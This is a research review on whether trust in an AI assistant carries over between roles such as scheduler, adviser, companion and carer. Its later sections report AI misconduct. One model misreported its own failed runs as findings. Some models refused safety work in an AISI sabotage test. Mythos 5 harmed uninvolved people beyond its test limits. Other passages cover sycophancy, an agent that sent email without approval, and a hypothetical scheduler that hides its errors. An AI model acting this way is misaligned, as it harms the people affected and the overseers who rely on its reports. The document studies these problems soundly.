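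These experiments do not settle whether warmth increases or reduces an AI's influence. Its effects on agreement and persuasion were both only just significant, and either could be due to chance. The tasks also differed. People who don't know which country has the most forest per person may readily accept a friendly chatbot's answer, but they may find praise and emojis out of place in a discussion of flood defences. Both experiments also used only a few minutes of cheerful writing, which does not reproduce the closeness a lonely person might feel towards an assistant after a year of daily conversation.

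### Companion-like behaviour

Behaving like a companion can lower trust. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used a language model to write both sides of 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The conversations ranged from factual questions to banter and emotional talk. In most of them, the chatbot had instructions to show one of 13 companion-like behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings, describing its own emotions or implying a romance with the user. A control version had no such instruction. People read the conversations and rated the chatbot.

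In a first study of 628 Americans, companion-like behaviour made a chatbot less likable and lowered cognitive trust. In a second, with 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, it again lowered likability and cognitive trust, and also lowered affective trust and how humanlike the chatbot seemed. The effects were small, with coefficients for cognitive trust of −0.13 in the first study and −0.04 in the second. In the first study, the drop in trust was larger and statistically significant among women and the older half of participants, but not significant among men or younger participants.

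Claims of a relationship with the user did the most consistent damage. In one example, the chatbot calls the user "my darling" in the middle of an answer about critical thinking. Participants in both studies judged other people's conversations and had no relationship with the chatbot themselves, so the endearment may well have seemed absurd to them. Someone who has used a companion app for months might find it natural.

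Another weakness of the comparison with the control version is that readers may have disliked any behaviour the researchers forced into a conversation, companionable or not. In the American study, cognitive trust was also lower for a chatbot instructed to mention that it was an AI whenever this was relevant, and for one that dismissed the user's feelings. The control version itself showed some companionable behaviour. An automated check found validation of the user in 57 per cent of the conversations whose instructions had not asked for it, so the studies may underestimate the effect of validation.

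Anthis and colleagues give reason to doubt that a friendly manner reliably makes an AI seem more competent, but they don't show what happens when a person first grows fond of an AI and then asks it for advice.

### From small talk to health advice

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, came closer to that sequence. They introduced 120 people to Drew, a social chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite dish and said it liked Italian food. Drew then talked about health and made a false statement, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew itself, a web page or another chatbot called Dr Kerry.

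All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement about equally, but participants thought better of Drew when it corrected itself. They rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of seven, compared with 4.79 after Dr Kerry's correction and 4.76 after the web page's. Their ratings of its expertise were also higher, at 5.52 compared with 4.72 and 4.78. Other participants rated Dr Kerry's expertise only slightly higher, at 5.59, even though Kerry had the title of doctor and Drew had made a mistake. Some participants said Drew seemed honest because it checked its own statements. Students in the smart home experiment may have reasoned similarly about the single assistant that admitted its failures.

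Participants found Drew more credible after self-correction than after the other methods. Sen and Lee describe self-correction as the only method that did not damage Drew's credibility, but their data can't show this, because participants rated Drew's trustworthiness and expertise only once, at the end, and Drew made a mistake in every group.

People who felt closer to Drew changed their belief more, but only when the correction came from Drew. This could mean that trust in a companion carries over to its advice. But the researchers did not assign closeness at random, and they measured it after the correction, so people who found the correction convincing may have felt closer to Drew because of it. Every participant also made small talk first, so no group's first conversation with Drew was about health. Half the participants could have started with a dull conversation about how to use the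 website instead. Another group could have chatted with Drew and then received the health advice from an unfamiliar chatbot.

*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) also used one chatbot in several contexts. Its 60 participants set the chatbot's personality for different tasks. Their trust in automation in general averaged 3.57 beforehand, and their trust in the chatbot averaged 3.85 afterwards. The two scores measure trust in different things, and everyone used the same chatbot, so the difference can't show whether trust carried over from one context to another.

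### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment in which people learn to trust an AI in one social role and then meet the same AI in another. The search covered preprints posted since 2024 but not medical databases or older research on robots, so such an experiment may exist. The closest study with a physical machine is still the evacuation study, in which a robot escorted people to a meeting and later pointed to an emergency exit.

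In an experiment to fill this gap, participants could use an AI scheduler to manage an invented week of appointments, earning a small payment for each one they keep. The researchers would randomly assign each participant a scheduler that makes few mistakes or many. Participants would then meet an assistant in a new role, as an adviser or a carer. For half of them, the assistant would be the same scheduler, with the same name and voice. For the others, it would be a new system from a different company. The researchers would describe both in the same words, and the assistant would perform identically for everyone in this role.

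As an adviser, the assistant answers questions about which medicines a fictional patient can safely combine, and some of its answers are wrong. The researchers count how often participants accept its correct and wrong answers. As a carer, it watches a simulated patient on camera while participants earn money from puzzles in another window. Participants can stop to check the camera themselves, and they lose money if the patient falls and nobody notices. Participants who check less often are relying more on the assistant.

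The carer should also act without being asked, such as by ringing a doctor, and participants should be able to cancel the call. Pochampally and colleagues point out that most research on trust tests AI that informs or recommends. When an AI acts, people also have to judge whether it should have acted, and a good record with appointments may matter less to that judgment.

For each role, the carry-over that belongs to the particular system is

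(familiar assistant after good scheduling − familiar assistant after bad scheduling) − (new assistant after good scheduling − new assistant after bad scheduling)

where each term is the average reliance in that group. Suppose people accept 70 per cent of the familiar adviser's answers after good scheduling and 55 per cent after bad. For the new adviser, the figures are 62 and 58 per cent. The first difference is 15 points and the second is 4, which leaves 11 points for the familiar assistant itself.

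To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting those 11 points, a study would need about 600 people in each of the four groups if each person made one decision, or about 225 if each made ten and the correlation between one person's decisions was 0.3. Sen and Lee had 40 in each group. With ten decisions per person, testing both roles on separate people would take about 1,800 participants. Giving everyone both roles to respond to would need fewer participants, but their experience with the adviser would then affect how they treated the carer.

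If participants lose far more money for a missed fall than for a wrong answer about medicines, they will rely less on the carer even when they think it just as competent as the adviser. One version of the experiment should make mistakes in both roles lose them the same amount, and participants should estimate the assistant's chance of success before they begin. The adviser and the carer should also send the same reminder to take a tablet, so that the two roles can be compared on one task.

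A last variation could separate ability from integrity. Among participants whose scheduler makes many mistakes, half would see it admit each one, and the rest would discover that it had altered the calendar to hide them. Both groups would have the same number of missed appointments. If people think integrity matters in every role, those who discovered the altered calendar should look at the patient more often than those whose scheduler admitted its mistakes.

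## Surveys and observation of people using AI in many roles

Outside the laboratory, people already change the roles they give to AI. Someone who first asks a chatbot for recipes may later ask it about a lump or tell it about a divorce. Surveys and donated conversations show how people use AI and what they think of it, but good and bad experiences were not randomly assigned, so it is hard to tell what changed people's trust. Most of this evidence concerns social roles or broad areas of life, though in one study of students only the task changes.

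### Which roles people accept

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) draws on a survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Respondents said whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in areas such as weather forecasting and religious advice. Each person answered for only five of the ten areas (full results, Pew Research Center, 2025).

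The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) asked 3,513 people in the United Kingdom how beneficial they thought each of eight uses of AI would be. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) is more relevant here because it asked 48,340 people in 47 countries how willing they were to trust AI. It assigned each person one use of AI at random. The table gives some of the results.

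| Survey | Answer counted | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, United States | AI should play at least a small role | Forecasting the weather | 74% |
| | | Searching for financial crimes | 70% |
| | | Developing new medicines | 66% |
| | | Providing mental health support | 46% |
| | | Advising people about their faith in God | 11% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, United Kingdom | AI is beneficial for this | Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 86% |
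| | | General-purpose language models | 63% |
| | | Robotic care assistants | 55% |
| | | Mental health chatbots | 36% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 47 countries | Willing to trust it | AI in healthcare | 52% |
| | | AI in general | 45% |
| | | Generative AI | 44% |
| | | AI in human resources | 42% |

In the American and British surveys, the same people gave different answers for different roles. Pew put the questions on financial crime and faith to the same half of its sample. If 70 per cent of them accepted AI in the first role and 11 per cent in the second, at least 59 per cent must have accepted it in the first but not the second. By the same reasoning, at least 27 per cent of the British sample saw a benefit in general-purpose language models but not in mental health chatbots, although both can run on the same kind of model.

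Neither survey measured trust itself. Someone might trust a chatbot to know the Bible and still think that a machine should not advise anyone about God. People may also have pictured different systems for different roles, since forecasting the weather and discussing someone's faith would take different software. Only 24 per cent of the British sample had heard of robotic care assistants before the survey, so most people based their answers about them on a short description rather than experience.

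In the 47-country survey, the gap between the most and least trusted uses was only 10 points. Countries differed much more, with 25 per cent of people in Finland and 79 per cent in Nigeria willing to trust AI. Healthcare came first in 42 of the 47 countries, but the survey described this kind of AI as something doctors use to inform their decisions. The University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers suggest that some of the trust is in the medical profession. No doctor is involved when the son asks the assistant about his mother's tablets.

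Averages like these show that the level of trust depends on the role, but not whether experience in one role changes trust in another. The same is true of the results from Italians who imagined using AI in insurance, medicine and relationships.

The American results also suggest that general openness to AI raises acceptance more in some roles than in others. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 88 per cent accepted AI in weather forecasting, compared with 62 per cent of those with a high school education or less. For developing medicines, the figures were 85 and 52 per cent. Yet most people at every level of education said that AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. A researcher who adjusts for general openness by the same amount in every role may therefore mistake the remaining differences in openness for trust carried over between roles.

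Surveys by the University of Melbourne and KPMG leave it unclear whether experience with AI raises or lowers trust in it. In 17 countries, the team could compare its latest results with those from 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Over the two years, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 per cent. The researchers think that people who used AI more became more aware of its limits. However, the surveys questioned different people in the two years, so they can't show whether individuals lost trust as they used AI more. In the latest survey, people who used AI more also tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.48, but this may be because people who already trust AI use it more.

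### How many roles people give a chatbot

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults whether and how they used chatbots. About half used one. Of these users, 86 per cent searched for information, 42 per cent sought medical advice and 40 per cent looked for diet and fitness information. Fewer used chatbots for emotional support or advice (20 per cent) or for companionship (8 per cent).

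These figures imply that many people use chatbots in more than one role. If 86 per cent of users search and 42 per cent seek medical advice, at least 28 per cent do both, though they may not use the same chatbot for each. The survey also asked about seven chatbots by name, and the shares of adults who used each one add up to 116 per cent, an average of more than two chatbots per user. If someone searches with Gemini and confides in ChatGPT, any effect of one on trust in the other is spillover between systems.

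People may also give a chatbot a role without thinking of it that way. In February, 20 per cent of all adults said they used chatbots to get medical advice. A Pew Research Center (2026) report published in August listed eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot, and 34 per cent of Americans had used one for at least one of those reasons. Nearly all of these people gave several. One of the listed reasons was to learn more about something a doctor may have told them. People might not call that medical advice, even though a wrong answer could do just as much harm.

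Embarrassment could similarly affect the figure for companionship. A woman who talks to a chatbot every evening may say in a survey that she uses it for fun or advice, because she doesn't want to say she is lonely.

A single survey cannot show the order in which people took up these uses. The shares fall steadily from searching to companionship, as they would if people began with practical uses and a few went on to personal ones, but some of the 8 per cent may have started with a companion and only later asked it for recipes. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could ask the same people the same questions a year later. AI companies could date each new use more precisely from their conversation logs.

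Even a clear move from practical to personal use would not prove that trust had carried over, because the person might have lost a partner in the meantime, or the company might have given its chatbot a warmer voice. Usage logs also show how much people rely on a system, not how much they trust it.

The percentages for chatbot users leave out people who distrusted chatbots too much to start using them. Among the half of adults who did not use chatbots, 45 per cent said a major reason was that they didn't trust the information to be accurate, and 54 per cent cited concern about their personal information as a major reason. A survey of users may therefore overstate how willing people are to extend a chatbot's role.

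### One agent and five tasks

Pochampally and colleagues watched 20 computer science undergraduates at one American university use a single AI system for several jobs. The system was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, browse the web and send messages. Each student completed the same five tasks in the same order, using invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task. The table also gives the researchers' own labels for how sensitive, important and reversible each task was.

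| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
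| Check an assignment before submission | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust was clearly lowest for the email. The researchers conclude that students withdrew trust because the agent's action was irreversible and visible to someone else, and that high stakes alone did not cause this. The stakes were higher when the agent checked the assignment, but students could look at the file themselves before submitting anything.

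Performance may explain part of the difference. The students rated the agent's success at the email task 3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for every other task, so some may have trusted it less with email because it wrote a mediocre one. Separating the two explanations would require an agent that wrote equally good emails for everyone but asked only half the students before sending them.

However, the students' comments support the researchers' explanation. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without checking with them, including students who thought the email was good. One had told it to send the email once it was written and still expected it to stop for approval. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", regret that the agent acted beyond what the user would have authorised, even if it did the job well. A milder form appeared in the scheduling task, where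 eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

In terms of the three grounds for trust, the students seem to have had more doubts about whether the agent would respect their authority than about its ability. A family might have the same doubts about a carer, since calling a doctor, like emailing a professor, can't be undone and is visible to others.

The researchers assigned every task, so they could not measure how often students would have chosen to delegate one. The nearest substitute is what students said they preferred. The researchers chose the 20 participants from 64 students they had surveyed. Of those 64, 42 per cent were comfortable sharing control with an automated system, 33 per cent preferred to do most things by hand, and only 6 per cent wanted to delegate fully. After using the agent, nine of the 20 participants said they would restrict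 it to low-risk personal tasks, while seven said they would use it for many everyday ones.

The fixed order of the tasks also gives a hint about carry-over. Trust fell in the email task, which came second, but rose to 3.95 in the next task, about where it had been before the email. The damage therefore seems to have been specific to sending email, since trust would probably have stayed low if students had lost trust in the agent as a whole. But every student did the email task, so we don't know whether they would have trusted the internship advice even more without it. Giving half the students the email task last would have answered that question.

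### From assistant to confidant

Many people start telling a general-purpose chatbot about their troubles, a move from practical work to care similar to the one in the household example. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions to find out why. They found that people were attracted to chatbots because a chatbot is always available and does not judge, and because users can stay anonymous and need not worry about burdening a friend.

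None of these attractions depends on the chatbot having done well in another role. A man may tell a chatbot about his debts because it is available at three in the morning and he is ashamed to tell his brother, and he might do the same with a chatbot he had never used before. If people confide in the same chatbot that writes their emails, that is therefore weak evidence that their trust in its writing carried over.

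Other people can also affect how much someone trusts a chatbot with personal matters. Huang and colleagues describe Reddit users endorsing or challenging one another's reliance on AI for support. If a dozen strangers tell a woman that her chatbot gives better advice than a therapist, she may trust it more without learning anything new from the chatbot.

The researchers warn that people who post on Reddit may not be representative of other users. Posters also choose which experiences to describe. People who feel that a chatbot saved or ruined their life have more reason to post than someone who asked one for comfort once and found the reply useless.

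### From companion to adviser

People may also start with a companion and come to rely on its advice. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for emotional reliance in conversations that adult users of Replika and Character.AI donated for research. They excluded transcripts that contained only role-play, leaving 114 transcripts from 110 people. Three to five coders read each transcript and marked the messages that showed any of 14 behaviours.

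In 58 transcripts, the user treated the AI as a real companion, for example by offering to listen to its experiences. In 22, the user treated its personal advice or judgement as credible. In 13, the user let the AI settle an emotional question, such as whether they were worrying too much about a relationship. About a tenth of the transcripts showed signs of harm, including two in which the conversation undermined the user's trust in their own judgement.

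Only 72 transcripts contained any of the 14 behaviours. Of these, 58 showed companionship and 22 showed trust in advice, so at least eight showed both. The counts do not show which came first. A user might grow fond of a companion and then believe what it says, or take its advice, find it helpful and then grow fond of it.

Because the coders worked through each transcript in order, a researcher could use their labels to check whether trust in advice usually follows companionship, but most of the conversations may be too short for that. Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, the median chat history covered about two and a half hours. A few very long histories raised the average to 92 days. Trust that takes months to develop would be visible in only a small part of this collection.

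Language models could extend the search to many more conversations. Nguyen and colleagues tested several on the same behaviours, and the best set-up for detecting trust in advice scored 0.912 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The test was easier than real use because one in five of its messages showed the behaviour, compared with about one in 63 in the full set of transcripts. A model would have more ordinary messages to misclassify in the full set, so it would raise more false alarms for each case it found.

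What people type also doesn't always reflect what they believe. A user may tell an AI companion that it is right about her sister and then ignore its advice. Nguyen and colleagues excluded only transcripts that were role-play throughout, so some of the remaining users may have been playing along. One of their examples of treating the AI as a companion is a user who asked to hear about its life as a spy.

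Recruiting current users probably makes trust in companions look more common than it is. The transcripts came from a survey of 303 people who already used the two apps, of whom 167 agreed to share their conversations. Suppose 100 people ask a companion for advice, and 70 find it poor and delete the app. A researcher who recruits current users a year later will find only the 30 who liked the advice and stayed. Their conversations may be full of advice they trust, even though most people who tried the companion as an adviser decided against it.

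Following everyone from the first day would avoid this problem. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) followed 22 adults for a month as they talked to Day, a companion chatbot the researchers had built. Day remained a companion throughout, so the study cannot show what happens when a companion becomes an adviser. The participants talked to Day for about 75 hours in total, an average of about 3.4 hours each, which is far less than a lonely person might spend with an assistant in a month.

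The study does show how little people may learn about a companion's purpose by talking to it. The researchers gave Day a goal for each conversation but didn't tell participants at first. Some felt pushed when it kept pressing them on a subject. When the researchers revealed the goals, some participants felt more in control, while others were disenchanted. The mother might talk to the assistant every afternoon and come to know its manner well without finding out whether the company designed it to keep her talking.

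## Tests of whether an AI system behaves equally well in every role

How far trust should carry over depends on the assistant and on the people who use it. If AI systems that do one job well nearly always do other jobs well, and are equally honest in all of them, then a year of keeping a calendar well is strong evidence of how an assistant would behave when providing care. Researchers can check this by giving many systems the same tests and comparing the results, without surveying people about their trust. Tests of ability vary only the task. Tests of conduct come closer to social roles because they give a model a position, such as coding assistant, but they mostly examine one position at a time.

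### How closely abilities go together

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two early analyses, by Burnell and colleagues and by Ilić and Gignac, which found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between tests.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses scores from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model running at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling requests at a bank, and the others cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long documents and following instructions. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated.

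*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single underlying ability could account for 75 per cent of the variation in scores, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent. If all the tests in each analysis were equally correlated with one another, those shares would imply average correlations of about 0.75 and 0.88.

| Analysis | Models or configurations | Tests | Average correlation |
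|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | about 0.75 (implied) |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | about 0.88 (implied) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 |

These figures suggest that it is sometimes reasonable to carry trust over from one task to another. Someone who finds that an AI is good at mathematics has some reason to expect it to be good at law.

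Some pairs of tests may be only weakly correlated even when the average correlation across tests is high. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge correlated at only 0.04. However, some of the paper's correlations came from as few as five models. If this one did, it would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.87 and 0.89, and so would be weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated.

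The bigger problem for the family is that Zhu's benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions and completes assigned tasks, and none of them resembles spending an afternoon with a frail woman. The correlation between how well a model keeps a calendar and how well it notices that a person has stopped eating could be much lower than 0.79.

### Why a good model can still be uneven

Scores in two roles can be highly correlated across models even when every model does much worse in one of them. If four assistants score 60, 70, 80 and 90 on scheduling, and 20, 30, 40 and 50 on care, the correlation is perfect, yet each assistant scores 40 points lower on care. A family that learns its assistant is the best of the four at scheduling can conclude that it is also the best at care, but if they expect it to score 90 on care, their estimate will be 40 points too high. The formula for how much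 a record should count avoids this mistake because it starts from the average for care, but a family reasoning informally might make it.

The correlation may also come almost entirely from some models being better than others overall. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) used visual reasoning tests designed for people to evaluate 39 models that can interpret images. Scores on tests of different abilities had an average correlation of 0.487. When the researchers subtracted each model's average score from all its scores, leaving only its relative strengths and weaknesses, the correlation fell to −0.06.

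The subtraction itself pushes correlations slightly below zero. With 20 unrelated scores, for example, it would produce an average correlation of about −0.05, so −0.06 is best read as no relationship. Tests of the same ability still correlated at 0.232, down from 0.698. So if the family's assistant is better with dates than its general standard suggests, it may also be better than expected with timetables, but this extra skill is no reason to expect it to exceed its general standard with medicines.

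The size of the correlation also depends on which models a researcher includes. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's overall level and a part specific to the test, and the specific part has a variance of 1. If the researcher includes old and new models whose overall levels have a variance of 4, two tests will correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Among a few leading models whose levels have a variance of only 0.25, the same two tests will correlate at 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

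Newer models are usually better at most things. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main underlying ability. A rough calculation from those figures suggests that two benchmarks that correlate at 0.79 across the whole set would correlate at about 0.65 among models released on the same day. A family that already knows it has a recent model from a leading company therefore learns less from the release date than a family that knows nothing about its assistant.

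Zhu also tested whether a single general score is enough to predict how a model will perform on a benchmark it has not yet been tested on. Predictions based on three underlying abilities were slightly more accurate than predictions based on one, with a squared error 0.037 lower on scores scaled to a variance of 1. Using three abilities helped with the simpler statistical methods, which predicted best, but made predictions worse with methods based on decision trees. A model's particular strengths therefore seem to contain a little information that its general score leaves out.

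### Equal scores and unequal work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmark results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's own staff do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

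A gap of this kind should not be surprising, even if benchmarks predict real work quite well. Suppose the index and the quality of work correlate at 0.79, the average that Zhu found between benchmarks. The standard deviation of work quality among models with the same index score would still be 61 per cent of the standard deviation among all models. For the gap in quality between two such models, the figure would be 87 per cent.

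The exact size of the gap deserves less weight. Epoch's October round gave six models only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the November round was about as small, a model's poor results on one or two tasks could account for much of the 17-point gap.

In the October results, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Keeping a calendar is one of the most clearly defined household tasks, whereas care often requires someone to notice whether a problem lies with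 the instruments or the patient.

Epoch listed what it would expect of an employee and counted how many of those expectations each model met. A score of 65 per cent therefore means that a model met 65 per cent of the expectations, not that it had a 65 per cent chance of success. Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. A carer who met 82 per cent of the job's requirements might cook, talk and tidy up perfectly every day but never check that the mother had taken her tablets.

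Epoch also divides its index by subject, which shows that a single model can perform better in some subjects than in others. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for Astra's successor, which came first over 206 tasks in 11 professional fields but did badly at software engineering. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells analysis of the industry and wrote the benchmark, so the agreement with Epoch is stronger evidence than the ranking.

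AI systems have succeeded at freelance work much less often than one might expect from their benchmark scores. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the share of paid projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and audio, that an AI completed at least as well as a professional. The share was 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The best AI managed 2.5 per cent when the test first appeared. A system can therefore outperform other AI systems in a role and still not be fit to perform it yet.

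Epoch's staff have dealt with this unevenness by deciding for each task whether to trust AI. They dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and they now partly automate that step in their daily work. They did not hand over designing graphics, where the model crammed too much information into a chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

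### Good conduct in a single role

Ability is only one of three grounds for trust, and there is less evidence about the other two. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether four leading models would sabotage AI safety research when acting as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They confirmed no case of sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do safety-relevant work.

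The result is reassuring about that role but hard to apply to other roles. A coding assistant that refuses legitimate research has failed its employer. An assistant equally ready to refuse might be a safer carer when the mother asks for a third sleeping tablet, or a worse one if it wouldn't discuss her medicines at all.

If a researcher watches a model 300 times and sees no sabotage or other misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials. A family that makes 1,000 calendar requests and never catches the assistant in a lie has stronger evidence by this measure, but only about how the assistant handles calendar requests.

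### A model's judgement and its actions

An adviser mostly says what ought to happen, whereas a carer has to do it. A family could easily treat good answers as evidence of good conduct. For example, a son might ask an AI assistant what it would do if his mother refused food for a day, get a sensible answer and conclude that it would do what it said.

Research at UK AISI gives a strong reason for caution. During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who were not involved in it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often carried out acts that, when asked directly, it described as harmful to real people. The problem was especially marked in Mythos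 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs of the original test. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 11 and 35 per cent. The rate for a household product would probably differ, because AISI had switched off safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general releases, and the task was nothing like housework. The separation between judgement and action is what matters for other roles, because it means a model can know what a good carer would do, and explain it well, without doing it.

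Comparing a model's average answers with its average behaviour may understate how often it acts against its own judgement, so researchers need both its answer and its behaviour for the same situation. Suppose a model calls an act harmful in 80 situations out of 100 and carries it out in 40. It saw no harm in only 20 situations, so it acted against its own judgement in at least 20 of the 40, and possibly in all of them.

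Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model frequently concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people affected were part of a simulation. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe that nothing is real. The same principle seems right for choosing a carer, because a person who would harm someone only after persuading himself, on poor grounds, that she did not exist is still dangerous to leave in charge of her.

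### Flattery and warmth

In its summary of the paper *Ask Don't Tell*, UK AISI says that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how much it tends to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. The title suggests that models are less sycophantic when users ask questions than when they make assertions.

An assistant's honesty could vary between roles even if the company gave it identical instructions in each, because people tend to ask an adviser questions but tell a companion things. A model that corrects a mistake in a question might let the same mistake pass in a statement. For example, a son might ask the assistant about his mother's medicines, "Can she take these two together?" His mother might tell the same assistant that her new tablets make her dizzy and she is better off without them.

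Companies can also train a model to be warmer, and *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that this makes it more sycophantic. The training data consisted of a model's replies, rewritten in a warmer style. The rewriting instructions were to use empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend, while leaving every fact unchanged, keeping new material short and using no emojis.

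Reliability fell even though the instructions protected the facts, which suggests that manner and accuracy are not separate. A company that gives a dependable scheduler a gentler voice to sell it as a companion therefore has reason to test the new version from the beginning. For the family, the change that makes the assistant pleasanter company for the mother may also make its answers about her tablets worse. In one of the experiments on users, a warm manner also made people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

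Warmth training is a mild example of narrow training with wide effects. A more alarming example is what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, starts to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. In people, too, one dishonest habit can be a sign of others, but being retrained by an employer for a single task seldom changes a person's character. When a company adjusts its model for one role, it may change how the model behaves in all of them.

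Researchers can test the effect of a role more directly by asking the same model the same kind of question in each role. They could ask about 200 pairs of medicines when the company's instructions describe the model as an adviser, and about another 200 comparable pairs when they describe it as a companion. If the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and the companion 80 per cent, a test of that size would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They could then repeat the questions after several hours of conversation about grief, to see whether the model becomes less likely to contradict someone who is upset. This would cost far less than an experiment in which hundreds of people learn to trust an assistant.

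### Which grounds for trust can carry over

The evidence for carry-over is strongest for ability. If care were as closely related to scheduling as one benchmark is to another, and the family already knew roughly how recent its model was, a correlation of about 0.65 would be reasonable. If the family's estimate of the assistant's scheduling then rose from 60 to 90 over a year, its estimate for care would rise from 60 to about 80. Care is probably less closely related to scheduling than that, and even 80 is well below the earlier threshold of 95 for care. The carry-over is more useful between similar tasks with modest stakes, such as appointments and train times.

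These tests give less support to the philosophical argument that integrity should carry over between roles more than skill does. A model may condemn an act as an adviser and commit it as an agent, and its honesty may depend on how someone phrases a remark. If an assistant has admitted its mistakes with the family's calendar, that is some evidence that it will admit future calendar mistakes, but not necessarily mistakes in other roles. Evidence of dishonesty is more useful. If the assistant conceals an error when little is at stake, there is no good reason to expect more honesty when a company has given it more to do and nobody is watching.

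None of the tests measures benevolence. A caring tone is its most obvious sign, but the research on warmth shows that a company can produce that tone by rewriting some training examples, so the tone is weaker evidence of benevolence.

### When an update replaces the model

All of this assumes that the assistant in the new role is the same model that earned the record. Companies often replace the model behind a product, and the new one may be better in most respects but worse in the one that matters. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, independent testers ranked it first among 152 configurations, according to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*. But it scored 45 per cent on a measure of how well a model avoids making things up, compared with 64 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A family that had learned from Opus 4.8 that its assistant would usually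 say when it did not know would have less reason to believe an answer about the tablets after a switch to Fable 5, even though the new model is more capable.

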